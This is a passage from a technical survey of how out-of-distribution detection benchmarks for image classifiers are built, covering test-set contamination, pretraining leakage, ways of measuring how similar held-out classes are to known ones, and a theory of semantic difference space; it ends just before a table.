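- **Small classes.** Each class needs 200 images, of which 50 are for testing and 150 are for estimating its difficulty, which Galil and colleagues use to sort the classes into severity levels.

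The second and third steps were added later. The earlier version of the work, *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), removed only small classes and broader or narrower terms, and kept 12,563 classes.

Some pairs of known and novel classes remain a matter of judgement. The monarch butterfly is a known class, and the viceroy, a different species, looks almost the same except for a black line across its hindwing. Each of the 525 networks that Galil and colleagues tested labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs. They keep the viceroy as a very hard novel class because an expert can tell the two apart, but their code lets users remove such lookalikes. Someone surveying butterflies would want a detector to flag viceroys, while someone organising general photos probably wouldn't. Cue balls and ping-pong balls, another such pair, differ mainly in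 what people do with them, which a close-up may not show.

Even careful filtering by class name misses many images that contain known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of the common out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet. They counted an image as novel only if it contained no object from the 1,000 known classes, even in the background.

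| Test set | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% |
| Galil and colleagues' filtered set | 38.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the contamination comes from overlapping classes, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. ImageNet's hierarchy doesn't capture all of these overlaps. For example, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, although most of its pictures show German shepherds. The rest of the contamination comes from things that happen to appear in a picture, which comparing class names would not reveal. A picture labelled "striped" in Textures may show a zebra, and a photograph of the sky may include a plane.

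This contamination puts a ceiling on the score. Suppose a detector is perfect and scores known objects the same way wherever they appear. If a share p of the supposedly novel images show known classes, its AUROC will be

(1 − p) × 100% + p × 50%

For Places, that is about 70%, and for Galil and colleagues' set it is 81%.

The ceiling lowers the scores of good detectors most. In one of Bitterwolf and colleagues' examples, a flying fox hangs in front of some oranges, which are a known class. A vision transformer confidently labels the picture as oranges, which counts as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 predicts "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counts as detecting a novel image.

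Bitterwolf and colleagues measured this effect by setting each detector's threshold to accept 95% of the known images and calculating the share of novel images it also accepted. After they removed the contaminated images from Species, this error rate fell by 25.6 percentage points for the maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 for the Mahalanobis score. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on Species were images that did contain a known class.

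Contamination can also raise a score if the novel images come from another source, as it did when detectors distinguished dogs in CIFAR-10 from dogs in Tiny ImageNet. About 15% of the Tiny ImageNet test images show CIFAR-10 classes, according to Yang and colleagues. They first picked out whole classes, such as six dog breeds and three kinds of cat, and then searched the remaining classes by hand for images containing objects from CIFAR-10 classes.

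Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that no automatic filter can replace looking at the images, because a filter good enough for hard cases would already solve the problem the test poses. They inspected all 5,879 images in their own dataset, NINCO, which has 64 classes. To help them remember the 1,000 ImageNet class names, they displayed a network's five best guesses next to each image. They dropped anything ambiguous and followed the wording of each known class strictly. For example, they did not treat Sumatran orangutans as novel, because one of the ImageNet class's names is "orangutan", even though the class's scientific name covers only the Bornean species.

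The older test sets remain in use. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) evaluates its detector on Places and Textures, among others. In *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues still describe these sets as rigorously filtered to avoid any overlap.

A class split of a single dataset can also leave known objects in the held-out images. Splitting ImageNet into animals and non-animals puts dog sleds, horse carts and ox carts among the non-animals, though most of those pictures show animals. The builder should look at a random sample from every held-out class. If a sample of 400 images contains no known objects, then with 95% confidence they appear in less than about 0.75% of the set it was drawn from.

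### Pretraining

Most researchers now fine-tune a large network on the known classes after downloading it from someone who trained it on a bigger dataset, rather than training one from random weights. Deleting memos from the fine-tuning data, as Balachandran did, does not change the documents used for pretraining.

For tests built from ImageNet, the larger dataset used for pretraining is usually ImageNet-21K, and the held-out classes often come from it too. A network pretrained on it has already learned, from labeled examples, to separate many of those classes from the known ones. Vaze and colleagues found that a vision transformer detected unknown classes better than expected from its accuracy on known classes, and they pointed out that its pretraining had included the "unseen" categories.

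Researchers normally pretrain on ImageNet before testing on datasets of bird species, cars and aircraft, but ImageNet contains some of the same classes. For their tests on such datasets, Vaze and colleagues instead started from a network pretrained without labels on Places, a collection of scene photographs. This reduces the network's exposure to the held-out classes but doesn't remove it. Street scenes contain cars, for example, although the network was never trained with labels that distinguish one car model from another.

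It is less clear how much pretraining exposure inflates scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues divided the NINCO classes into those that overlap with ImageNet-21K and those that don't. The table shows the share of novel images that the Mahalanobis score wrongly accepted, so lower is better.

| Network | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Classes not in ImageNet-21K | Classes in ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|
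| ViT-B | No | 56.6% | 60.6% |
| ViT-B | Yes | 31.7% | 26.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | No | 59.3% | 66.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 31.0% | 52.6% |

If exposure to the exact class were the main cause of the improvement, scores in the last column should rise more than those for the other group. They do for ViT-B, by 34 points compared with 25, but for ConvNeXt-B they rise only half as much, by 14 points compared with 28. The comparison is uneven because one group has nine classes and the other has 55, but pretraining clearly helps with classes that were absent from its labels.

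Pretraining on a held-out class doesn't guarantee that a detector will flag it, either. A vision transformer trained to recognise all the ImageNet-21K classes labels 92% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals as fur seals. Yet the best detector in the study, which starts from ImageNet-21K pretraining, accepts 98% of them as known, and networks often label them as sea lions. Apparently, either fine-tuning on the known classes lost the information from pretraining or the detector failed to use it.

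More pretraining data doesn't always improve detection. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K gave the strongest detectors on NINCO, while pretraining on captioned web images was often little better than pretraining on ImageNet's 1,000 classes alone.

### Models trained on the web

With CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures, a researcher holds out a class by leaving its name off a list of phrases. CLIP converts images and phrases into points in a shared space. To test it on CIFAR-10 with animals as the known classes and vehicles as the novel ones, the researcher writes "a photo of a cat" and similar phrases for the other five animals. The detector measures how closely a picture matches each phrase, turns the six results into probabilities with softmax, and treats a low maximum as a sign of novelty. Miyai and colleagues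 explain that this is called "zero-shot" detection because it uses no images of the known classes in training or at test time. Trucks count as novel in this test even though CLIP's training data surely included many of them.

Li and colleagues consider this a flaw in the tests and call it information leakage. They warn that CLIP's pretraining may lead it to mistake a novel image for a known class. They also warn that some methods that give CLIP negative phrases, such as "not a cat", may get inflated scores because they identify the novel images directly instead of inferring that they are novel. Other methods give CLIP extra names for things outside the known list. If "truck" is one of these names, the method recognises trucks the same way it recognises cats, so its score is little evidence of how well it handles objects that CLIP can't name. Li and colleagues recommend testing on specialised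 images, such as pathology slides and satellite images, which overlap less with what CLIP has seen.

Individual images can leak as well as whole classes. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that a CLIP-style model was 14.1 points more accurate on test images with near-identical copies in its pretraining data than on the other test images. This was a classification test, and widely copied images may be easier to classify even without leakage. But if the known and held-out images in a split leaked at different rates, the difference could affect a detector's score.

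*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022), which introduced the softmax method described above, presents the opposing view. It defines novelty relative to the classes in the task, regardless of what the pretraining data contained. The detector is meant to protect a classifier from inputs that belong to none of its classes, and a deployed classifier built on CLIP will have had the same pretraining as the detector.

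Rejecting unlisted objects remains difficult even with web-scale training. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) found that vision-language models often assign a listed name to an object that isn't on the list. Adding more and more names made the models worse at both recognizing listed objects and rejecting unlisted ones.

These two views differ on what the score is for. A test with exposed classes is realistic if a shop's sorting system runs on CLIP and the unexpected items are ordinary objects that nobody listed. The same test would be misleading for a newly discovered disease or a product released after training, because no training caption could have named it. A good score on trucks is weak evidence that a system would detect such cases.

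One way past the dispute is to measure which concepts a model recognises. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, argue that a list of labels no longer describes what a model recognises. They tested 37 vision-language models on 30,752 images of up to 560 concepts, including fictional and culturally specific ones. They counted an image-concept pair as recognised if the image matched the concept's name more closely than 95% of ordinary background pictures matched any name in the test. The models recognised between 1.3% and 79.8% of the pairs. On a harder subset, the best model recognised 59.6%.

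So web training has not made every concept familiar, though the exact figures need some caution. Many of the images came from web searches, and some may not show the concept they are filed under. Luo and colleagues built the harder subset from pairs that an early CLIP model matched poorly, which would tend to collect any mislabeled images along with the hard ones. Some of their categories, such as unusual viewpoints, also concern how an object appears rather than what it is.

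A builder can apply the same idea to a class split by giving the model the name of each held-out class and checking whether it recognises the images. The builder can then report detection separately for recognised and unrecognised classes, and should also name the pretraining data, which affects the result. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) compared models with equal accuracy on the known classes and found that those trained on OpenAI's data detected novel images better than those trained on LAION, a public collection, in three of its five tests. Outsiders can search LAION's captions for a held-out class, but OpenAI has not released its dataset. For a dataset as small as CIFAR-10, the builder can also train a second network from random weights on the known classes alone and publish both scores.

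## Choosing how close the held-out classes are to the known ones

Detectors do worse on the random splits of CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR+10. In a random split, a detector may train on dogs and then have to flag cats. In CIFAR+10, it trains on four kinds of vehicle and has to flag ten kinds of animal. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors on both tests.

| Detector | Random CIFAR-10 splits | CIFAR+10 |
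|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, short training | 67.7% | 81.6% |
| Maximum logit, longer training | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| SpHOR | 94.5% | 98.2% |

The first row comes from networks trained for only 30 passes through the training images. Vaze and colleagues trained the same small network for 600 passes, distorted the images in more varied ways, and used the maximum logit as the score. In *SpHOR*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025) trained the network to give each known class its own direction in feature space before adding a classifier.

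Longer training cut the gap between the two tests from 14 points to about 4, but both scores are now close to 100%, which leaves little room for a gap. The maximum logit still puts about 6.4% of pairs in the wrong order on the random splits, three times the rate on CIFAR+10.

Some of this may come from differences in the known classes rather than from how similar the held-out classes are to them. The random splits have six known classes and CIFAR+10 has four, and a network can usually learn four classes more easily than six. Which classes are known also differs. A cleaner comparison would keep the known classes and the trained network fixed and change only the held-out classes.

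### Why relatives are hard to flag

A network trained to tell dogs from trucks relies on features such as fur, legs and wheels. A cat has fur and legs, so the network is likely to classify it as a dog with some confidence. In *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) averaged a classifier's probabilities over all the images in each held-out class. When a held-out class was closely related to some of the known classes, the classifier gave those known classes fairly high probabilities. For unrelated images, it usually spread the probability over many classes. In their ImageNet test, the classifier was slightly more confident on held-out images related to known classes than on the known images it misclassified.

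Krumpl and colleagues' two-dimensional map of the features from their wheat test shows a similar pattern. Held-out foods covered the largest area and overlapped with several clusters of known wheat varieties, while less similar objects formed tighter groups farther away.

A class's relationship to the known classes doesn't always predict how hard it is to flag. Kim and colleagues' classifiers assigned many close-up photographs of textures to "forest", although textures aren't related to forests in any ordinary sense. A class with a known relative can also be easy to flag. In Ahmed and Courville's single-class CIFAR-10 splits, deer were the easiest class to flag even though horses were a known class, while automobiles were the hardest. Perhaps automobiles look so much like trucks that the classifier gives "truck" nearly all the probability, while a deer looks a bit like several animals, so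 the probability is divided among them.

How close the held-out classes should be depends on what the detector is for. Kim and colleagues point out that a system for telling dogs from cats doesn't need to flag a new breed of dog, but a system for naming breeds does.

### Distance in a class hierarchy

Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to test detectors on held-out classes with different levels of similarity to the known ones. It has four parts, covering ImageNet, birds, cars and aircraft. Each part has one fixed set of known classes and at least two groups of held-out classes, so researchers can test the same trained network on both easy and hard groups.

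In the ImageNet part, the 1,000 standard classes are known, and the candidates for holding out are roughly 10,000 other classes from the parent dataset. Vaze and colleagues grouped them as follows:

1. Count the steps in the WordNet tree from a candidate to each of the 1,000 known classes.
2. Add up the 1,000 distances.
3. Sort the candidates by this total, then take a hard group of 1,000 classes with low totals and an easy group of 1,000 with high ones.

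Suppose a small tree divides things into animals and vehicles, animals into dogs and cats, and vehicles into boats and cars. The known classes are beagle, poodle, whippet and canoe. A tabby cat is four steps from each dog breed (up to "cat", up to "animal", down to "dog", down to the breed) and six steps from the canoe, for a total of 18. A kayak is two steps from the canoe but six from each dog breed, for a total of 20.

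The kayak therefore counts as the easier class, although a classifier would surely confuse it with a canoe. The sum ranks candidates that are moderately close to many known classes as harder than those that are very close to one. The distance to the nearest known class seems a better guide to difficulty. It is 2 for the kayak and 4 for the cat, so the kayak would count as harder.

Even with this flaw, the hard group is harder to detect than the easy one. The maximum logit has an AUROC of 78.7% on the easy group and 72.8% on the hard group. ARPL+, a more elaborate open-set method, has AUROCs of 79.3% and 74.0%.

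**Closeness matters more than the number of held-out classes.** Vaze and colleagues also held out 1,000 classes at random and then 10,000. The tenfold increase lowered AUROC by about 0.6 points, while switching from the easy group to the hard one lowered it by 5 to 6 points. Openness, which Scheirer and colleagues proposed in 2013, is again a poor guide to difficulty. Under the version of the formula with a factor of 2, openness rises from 18% to 59% with the tenfold increase but is 18% for both the easy and the hard group.

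The real effect of closeness is probably larger than 6 points. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that known classes appear in more of the easy group's images than the hard group's, which should lower the easy group's score more.

Such images also make the whole benchmark look harder than it is. *ClusterMine* (2025) reports AUROCs of 80% to 86% for six CLIP-based detectors on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, and 92% to 96% on a hand-picked collection with almost no known classes. Readers can't tell how much of that difference comes from closely related classes and how much from mislabelled images.

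Kim and colleagues used a simpler rule that counts a held-out class as near if it shares a superclass, or parent category, with at least one known class. CIFAR-100 suits this rule because its makers sorted the 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five. The flower superclass, for example, contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. Kim and colleagues picked two classes at random from each superclass as known and held out the other three. If roses and tulips are known, the detector has to flag orchids, poppies and sunflowers. This gives 40 known classes and 60 near held-out ones.

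For ImageNet, they started with 200 known classes and looked up each one's parent in WordNet. The parent of "plunger" is "hand tool", which also covers "can opener", so "can opener" became a candidate for the near group. They then drew 200 near classes at random from the candidates.

The far classes came from other datasets, and they were not always easier to detect than the near ones. On ImageNet, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 77.5% on the near classes and 81% to 83% on food, assorted objects and places. On CIFAR, its AUROC was 72.2% on the near classes, which was slightly higher than on scenes (70.5%) or textures (70.7%) and only a little lower than on house numbers (74.9%).

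The scenes came from LSUN, which many earlier papers had treated as an easy test. Kim and colleagues noticed that careless resizing had left artefacts in the usual small versions of these images, so they made new ones. The Mahalanobis score had reached 98.2% on the old images with CIFAR-100 as the known data, but it fell to 51.8%, little better than guessing, on the new images with the 40 known classes. The change in known classes can hardly explain a fall of 46 points. Far classes seem to owe at least some of their reputation for being easy to faults in the images.

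The same kind of division works for text with hierarchical labels. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a tool for building text classifiers, calls held-out classes "close" if they share a broad category with a known class and "mid" if they belong to a different category in the same dataset.

**ImageNet-X**, introduced in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection...* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025), splits the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 500 known and 500 held-out classes, with 25,000 test images for each side. Noda and colleagues grouped the classes by their immediate parent, which gave 558 groups, and put half of each group on each side. For example, Dalmatians are known and Great Pyrenees dogs are held out.

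However, many groups can't be halved. If 558 groups contain 1,000 classes, at least 116 groups have only one class, which has no sibling on the other side of the split. Some of the held-out classes may therefore be quite easy to detect.

Noda and colleagues ran nine CLIP-based detectors on ImageNet-X and on two cross-dataset tests. The usual test combines plants, textures and assorted photographs, and the harder one combines NINCO with the hard ImageNet group from the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The table gives the AUROC of five of the nine:

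| Detector | Usual test | Harder test | ImageNet-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| EOE | 93.1% | 67.9% | 77.1% |
| CLIPN | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% |

All nine detectors scored between 90% and 95% on the usual test, and between 67% and 81% on ImageNet-X. NegLabel ranked first on the usual test but second to last on ImageNet-X, while NegPrompt rose from fifth to first. Someone who chose the top detector on the usual test would therefore have picked one of the worst for recognising new dog breeds.

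NegLabel's design may explain its fall. It gives CLIP a list of extra names and flags an image that matches the extra names better than the known ones. The extra names are the WordNet entries least similar to the known classes (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026, *Fi-ImageNet-1k*). Such a list should help with a house plant or a brick wall, but it is unlikely to include anything close to a Great Pyrenees. EOE instead uses a language model to generate names of plausible outliers. It beats NegLabel by five points on ImageNet-X but trails it on the other two tests.

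The scores in the last two columns aren't a good measure of which test is harder. ImageNet-X has half as many known classes, and most images in the harder cross-dataset test come from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which has many mislabelled pictures.

### Visible attributes

For birds, Vaze and colleagues could measure similarity more directly. Their dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds, has 200 species, and every photograph is labeled for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. For each species, they listed how often each attribute appears, then scaled the list so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. To compare two species, they multiplied the matching entries and added the products. A result of 1 means that the attributes appear in the same proportions in both species.

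Here is the calculation with two attributes and two known species:

| Species | Hooked bill | Yellow breast | Similarity to A | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known A | 0.8 | 0.6 | | |
| Known B | 0 | 1 | | |
| Held-out X | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Held-out Y | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

The similarity of X to A is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Vaze and colleagues judge a held-out species by its most similar known species, so X, at 0.96, is harder than Y, at 0.80. They sorted 100 held-out species this way into 32 easy, 34 medium and 34 hard ones. They had also tried a million choices of the 100 known species and kept the one that gave the hardest test, so we can learn little from the scores about a typical division of the birds.

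The aircraft splits are based on the hierarchy in the class names. If the Airbus A330-200 is known, the A330-300 is a hard class because it belongs to the same family. An A320 is a medium class if no other member of its family is known, because it shares only the manufacturer with a known class. A Boeing is easy if no Boeing is known. For cars, a hard class differs from a known one only in its year, while an easy class is a different model from the same make.

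The table gives AUROCs for these datasets, with the medium classes counted as hard. Vaze and colleagues started from a network pretrained on scenes, and Bahavan and colleagues trained the SpHOR networks from random weights, so neither column's results benefit from ImageNet's labelled birds and cars.

| Dataset | Known classes | Maximum logit, easy / hard | SpHOR, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 88.3% / 79.3% | 87.5% / 77.5% |
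| Aircraft | 50 | 90.7% / 82.3% | 89.7% / 81.5% |
| Cars | 98 | – | 93.0% / 81.1% |

Scores were 8 to 12 points lower on the hard classes, a larger drop than on ImageNet. Vaze and colleagues also scored the three groups of birds separately by average precision. The maximum logit reached 67% on the easy species, 58% on the medium ones and 47% on the hard ones. Chance is about 25% for each group, so the attributes seem to order the species by difficulty.

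A detector that barely works on any new class won't show the effect of similarity. Bahavan and colleagues also tried a nearest-neighbour score on the features of a more conventional classifier trained from random weights. It did no better on the easy classes than on the hard ones, scoring 52.5% on the easy birds and 54.0% on the hard ones, and 63.4% and 65.0% on the cars.

### The tested model's own confidence

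Galil and colleagues avoid taxonomies and attributes and let the network under test determine which classes are hard for it. Their method starts from the filtered ImageNet-21K classes:

1. Run the classifier on the 150 images of each class set aside for estimating difficulty, and average its confidence, usually the maximum softmax probability. A higher average means a harder class, because the classifier is more inclined to accept its images as known.
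2. Sort all the held-out classes by this average.
3. Slide a window along the sorted list, one class at a time. The window is as wide as the number of known classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. Each position gives one group.
4. Keep 11 of these groups, evenly spaced from the easiest to the hardest, and call them severity levels 0 to 10.

Suppose a classifier is trained on two classes, monarch butterflies and beagles. Its average confidence is 0.2 on teapots, 0.3 on bicycles, 0.5 on moths, 0.6 on swallowtail butterflies and 0.9 on viceroy butterflies. A window of two classes can take four positions along this ordering. The easiest group is teapots and bicycles, and the hardest is swallowtails and viceroys. The method groups the two butterflies using only the classifier's confidence, without any information about how insects are related.

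Galil and colleagues applied this to 525 networks. Detection got worse as severity rose and was close to chance at level 10, even for the best network. This is partly because the method fills level 10 with the classes the classifier accepts most confidently. Classes whose pictures often show known objects probably also end up in the top levels. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that this fault is common in this filtered set.

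An average over all levels can hide differences between them. On average, the best CLIP model beats 96% of the other networks, but at level 10 it falls below the median. Galil and colleagues suspect that CLIP does worse there because it compares images with names, and names can share words, as "viceroy butterfly" and "monarch butterfly" do. For one vision transformer, replacing the maximum softmax probability with ODIN raised AUROC by 0.4% at level 0 and by 9% at level 10.

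They conclude that a few levels are usually enough for choosing a network, because the rankings at different levels are similar. This is true from level 1 to level 8, where the rank correlation between any two levels is at least 0.84 (1 would mean identical rankings). But the correlation is only 0.58 between levels 5 and 10, and 0.38 between levels 0 and 10. Someone who cares about lookalikes should test on the hardest classes, because the best network on ordinary classes may not be the best on those.

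### Taxonomy is not appearance

Classes that are close in meaning can look very different, as plungers and can openers do, although both are hand tools. A classifier can also confuse classes that are unrelated in meaning. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) ran a scene classifier on ImageNet photographs and found that it labelled towers, lighthouses and telescopes as bank vaults, apparently because they are round. They also found that WordNet distances miss the link between an object and the place where it usually stands. For example, a photograph of a bed usually shows a bedroom, however far apart the two words are in WordNet.

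The tree itself is uneven. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) reports that ImageNet's branches have from 5 to 19 levels, and that 30% of the classes can be reached by more than one path. A class at the end of a long branch is many steps from everything outside that branch, regardless of what it looks like. When building ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues found that the class "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, although it is neither above nor below "cattle" in WordNet. If "cattle" were a known class, "herbivore" would seem novel based on its distance in the tree.

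Vaze and colleagues accept part of this objection. They call the car groups the most troublesome to define, because the names may not reflect how similar the cars look. They defend the aircraft groups by arguing that planes from the same manufacturer look more alike, and they show example pictures in which the hard classes resemble their nearest known class far more than the easy ones do. Kim and colleagues defend their ImageNet groups by pointing out that the classifier was generally more confident on near classes than on far ones. Both replies support the groups as a whole, but many individual classes could still be exceptions like the can opener.

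Recalcati and colleagues show that the choice of distance measure can change which detector performs better. They treated scenes as known and labeled ImageNet classes as known or novel by their WordNet similarity to the scenes. On these tests, a separate detector trained on the network's features had a higher AUROC than the maximum logit, for example 70.9% against 68.9%. When they sorted the classes by hand instead, the maximum logit generally did better. The hand-sorted version also included pictures from another dataset, so the new labels may not be the only cause of the difference.

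Alternatively, a builder can measure visual distance with a separate network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compares whole datasets by the distance between their CLIP features and sorts them into near, mid and far groups. On three of the four distance measures, three sizes of CLIP produced similar orderings, with rank correlations of at least 0.83. The fourth measure, which compares images with class names, was unstable. A builder could use the same approach for individual classes, but three versions of CLIP can make the same errors.

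### Fitting the test to a model

Any test that uses a network to find hard images will be hardest for that network. ImageNet-O consists of pictures from outside the 1,000 standard classes to which a ResNet-50 had confidently given one of the standard labels. When Galil and colleagues ran their 525 networks on it, ResNet-50 did worst. Almost any new network would therefore look like an improvement over ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O.

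The standard ImageNet suite has a milder form of this problem. According to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, its near and far groups reflect how difficult each dataset is for detectors, because ImageNet's classes are too varied for a strict division by meaning. Lower scores on the near group then don't show that similarity makes detection hard, because those datasets were put in the group for their low scores.

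Rozumnyi and colleagues found a source of hard images that doesn't depend on any one network's mistakes. They searched the ImageNet validation set for pictures that the original labellers had wrongly assigned to a known class. One was a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. They started with 2,597 pictures that a recent relabelling project had failed to match to any of the 1,000 classes. Two trained annotators checked each picture, and a third joined them when they disagreed. Only 655 pictures showed a clearly identifiable object from outside the 1,000 classes. Another 962 showed a known class, and the annotators couldn't settle the remaining 980.

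Over half of the 655 pictures show a close relative of the class in their original label, such as a different breed or a nearly identical instrument. The pictures went through the same collection process as the known ones, as in a class split. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, every combination of network and detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried also accepted at least 51% of the 655. The pictures are in the set because people mislabelled them, so it may favour objects that confuse people over objects that confuse networks, but it isn't biased against any particular network.

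Galil and colleagues fit the test to each network separately. They found that most classes can fall at any severity level, depending on the network, so there may be no classes that are hard in general. The viceroy is one of the few exceptions, as it is hard for nearly all networks.

The difficulty is that two networks are then tested on different groups. Galil and colleagues reply that each network should be tested on what is hardest for it. They also offer a proof that the scores at level 10 are comparable. Suppose network A scores 60% on its own hardest group and network B scores 55% on its own. A must score at least 60% on any other group, including B's hardest one, so it beats B there too.

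This argument doesn't show that A is better overall, since it would still hold if B scored 90% on the group where A does worst. It applies only to level 10 and, in reverse, to level 0, not to the nine levels in between.

The proof also assumes that the group with the highest average confidence has the lowest AUROC, which isn't always true. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.8 on every known image. If it has 0.7 on every picture of a teapot, the average is 0.7 and a detector can separate teapots from the known images perfectly. If it has 0.9 on half the pictures of moths and 0.3 on the other half, the average is only 0.6 but the AUROC is 50%. The method would rank teapots as the harder class, even though the detector does worse on moths.

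Severity levels are therefore most useful for studying one network, for example to see where a new detector score helps. Researchers comparing networks all need to use the same held-out classes, chosen before anyone runs a detector on them.

### Two distances in one split

A builder can include near and far classes in the same benchmark and train only one network. With CIFAR-10, the known classes could be birds, deer, dogs, frogs and horses. Cats would be the near held-out class, because they resemble dogs, and the four vehicles would be the far classes. Both AUROCs would use the same 5,000 known test images, so the number of known classes couldn't explain a difference between them, as it might for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR+10.

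A result from one near class is weak evidence, so the builder should repeat the test with other animals held out. CIFAR-100 offers more near classes because it groups its classes into superclasses. A builder can keep some kinds of animal as known, hold out others from the same superclasses as near classes, and hold out all the vehicles as far ones.

The two scores should stay separate, because an average depends on how many images of each kind the builder included. It also helps to publish the classifier's average confidence on each held-out class. If the classifier is no more confident on cats than on trucks, readers can see that the near class wasn't near for that network.

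## What the training labels allow a classifier to detect

How hard it is to flag a held-out class depends on the labels of the known classes, as well as on what the held-out class looks like. A classifier trained on photographs of 100 dog breeds has to learn differences in ears, coats and muzzles if each breed has its own label. If all those photographs are labeled "dog", and the other labels are things like "teapot" and "bus", the classifier can ignore those differences. It will then probably treat a held-out breed, such as the husky, like any other dog.

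Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, turned this idea into a theory, tested it on images and proposed a check for benchmarks.

### The theory for a linear classifier

The theory starts with the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds the results to get a logit for each class, and applies softmax. Each known class has a centre, the average position of its examples. If the centres of k classes are μ₁ to μₖ, the semantic difference space is

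S = span(μ₁ − μ₂, μ₂ − μ₃, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ)

The span S contains every direction made by adding multiples of these differences. Long and colleagues call the directions at right angles to S the covariate space. With k classes, S has at most k − 1 independent directions, so it has only one for a classifier of cars and trucks and up to 999 for a classifier of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Their first theorem concerns two classes whose examples form Gaussian clouds with the same spread. If the two centres differ only in the covariate space, the trained classifier's outputs have the same distribution for both classes, however far apart the centres are. No score based on those outputs can therefore separate the two classes.

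The centres of the known classes all have the same position along a covariate direction, so an example's position along it gives no information about its label. Putting weight on that direction therefore doesn't help the classifier, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training includes, shrinks that weight towards zero.

**A four-dimensional example.** Long and colleagues trained a linear classifier on four known classes with these centres:

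- (2, 2, 2, 2)
- (2, −2, 2, 2)
- (−2, 2, 2, 2)
- (−2, −2, 2, 2)

The first centre minus the second is (0, 4, 0, 0), and the first minus the third is (4, 0, 0, 0), so S consists of the first two dimensions. All four centres have the same third and fourth coordinates, so those dimensions make up the covariate space. The researchers rotated the data at random before training so that the classifier couldn't benefit from this alignment with the axes.

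They then tested six novel classes against examples of the first known class, using the maximum softmax probability:

| Centre of novel class | Distance from first known centre | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0 | 51.6% |
| (2, 2, −2, 2) | 4.0 | 51.4% |
| (2, 2, −2, −2) | 5.7 | 50.5% |
| (0, 2, 2, 2) | 2.0 | 78.4% |
| (0, 2, −2, 2) | 4.5 | 78.6% |
| (0, 2, −2, −2) | 6.0 | 79.5% |

The first row had to be near 50%, because that "novel" class is identical to the known one. More surprisingly, the detector can't tell the novel class from the known one in the third row, even though the novel class's centre is almost three times as far from the known class as in the fourth row. Two other scores gave about 50% on the first three rows and 73% to 75% on the rest.

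In this theory, a novel class must differ from the known classes within S to be detected, but such a difference doesn't guarantee detection. A novel class centred at (6, 2, 2, 2) differs in this way, but it lies farther than the first class from the boundary between the first and third classes. The classifier would therefore be more confident about it than about the first class, and the AUROC would fall below 50%.

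**Assumptions.** The proof for the linear case relies on the following:

- Each known class is a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction, and straight boundaries can separate the centres.
- Throughout training, the classifier gives every class the same average probability.
- If a class has a positive weight on some input number, its probability tends to rise with that number across the data, and a negative weight has the opposite effect.
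- Training uses the standard classification loss plus weight decay, with small steps.

A second theorem covers more general models by dropping the Gaussian clouds and the linear classifier. It assumes that the input components vary independently and that the model's response to a covariate component has a constant slope within the region studied. The independence assumption does not hold for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Long and colleagues describe the theorem as a conceptual extension rather than a full account of how deep networks train.

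The linear theorem also covers only the classifier's outputs. A Mahalanobis detector applied directly to the four input numbers would separate the third row almost perfectly. The theory therefore applies to distance-based detectors only if a real network has discarded the covariate directions from its features.

### One hundred breeds, with and without their names

To test the theory on photographs, Long and colleagues used the dog classes in ImageNet, which they count as 126. They picked 100 at random as known classes and held out the other 26. They trained two ResNet-50 networks from random weights. One had a separate label for each of the 100 known breeds. The other had a single "dog" label for all 100, plus 99 non-dog classes, so both networks had 100 outputs.

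The table gives the average AUROC over three training runs. The non-dogs are 20 further ImageNet classes that neither network trained on.

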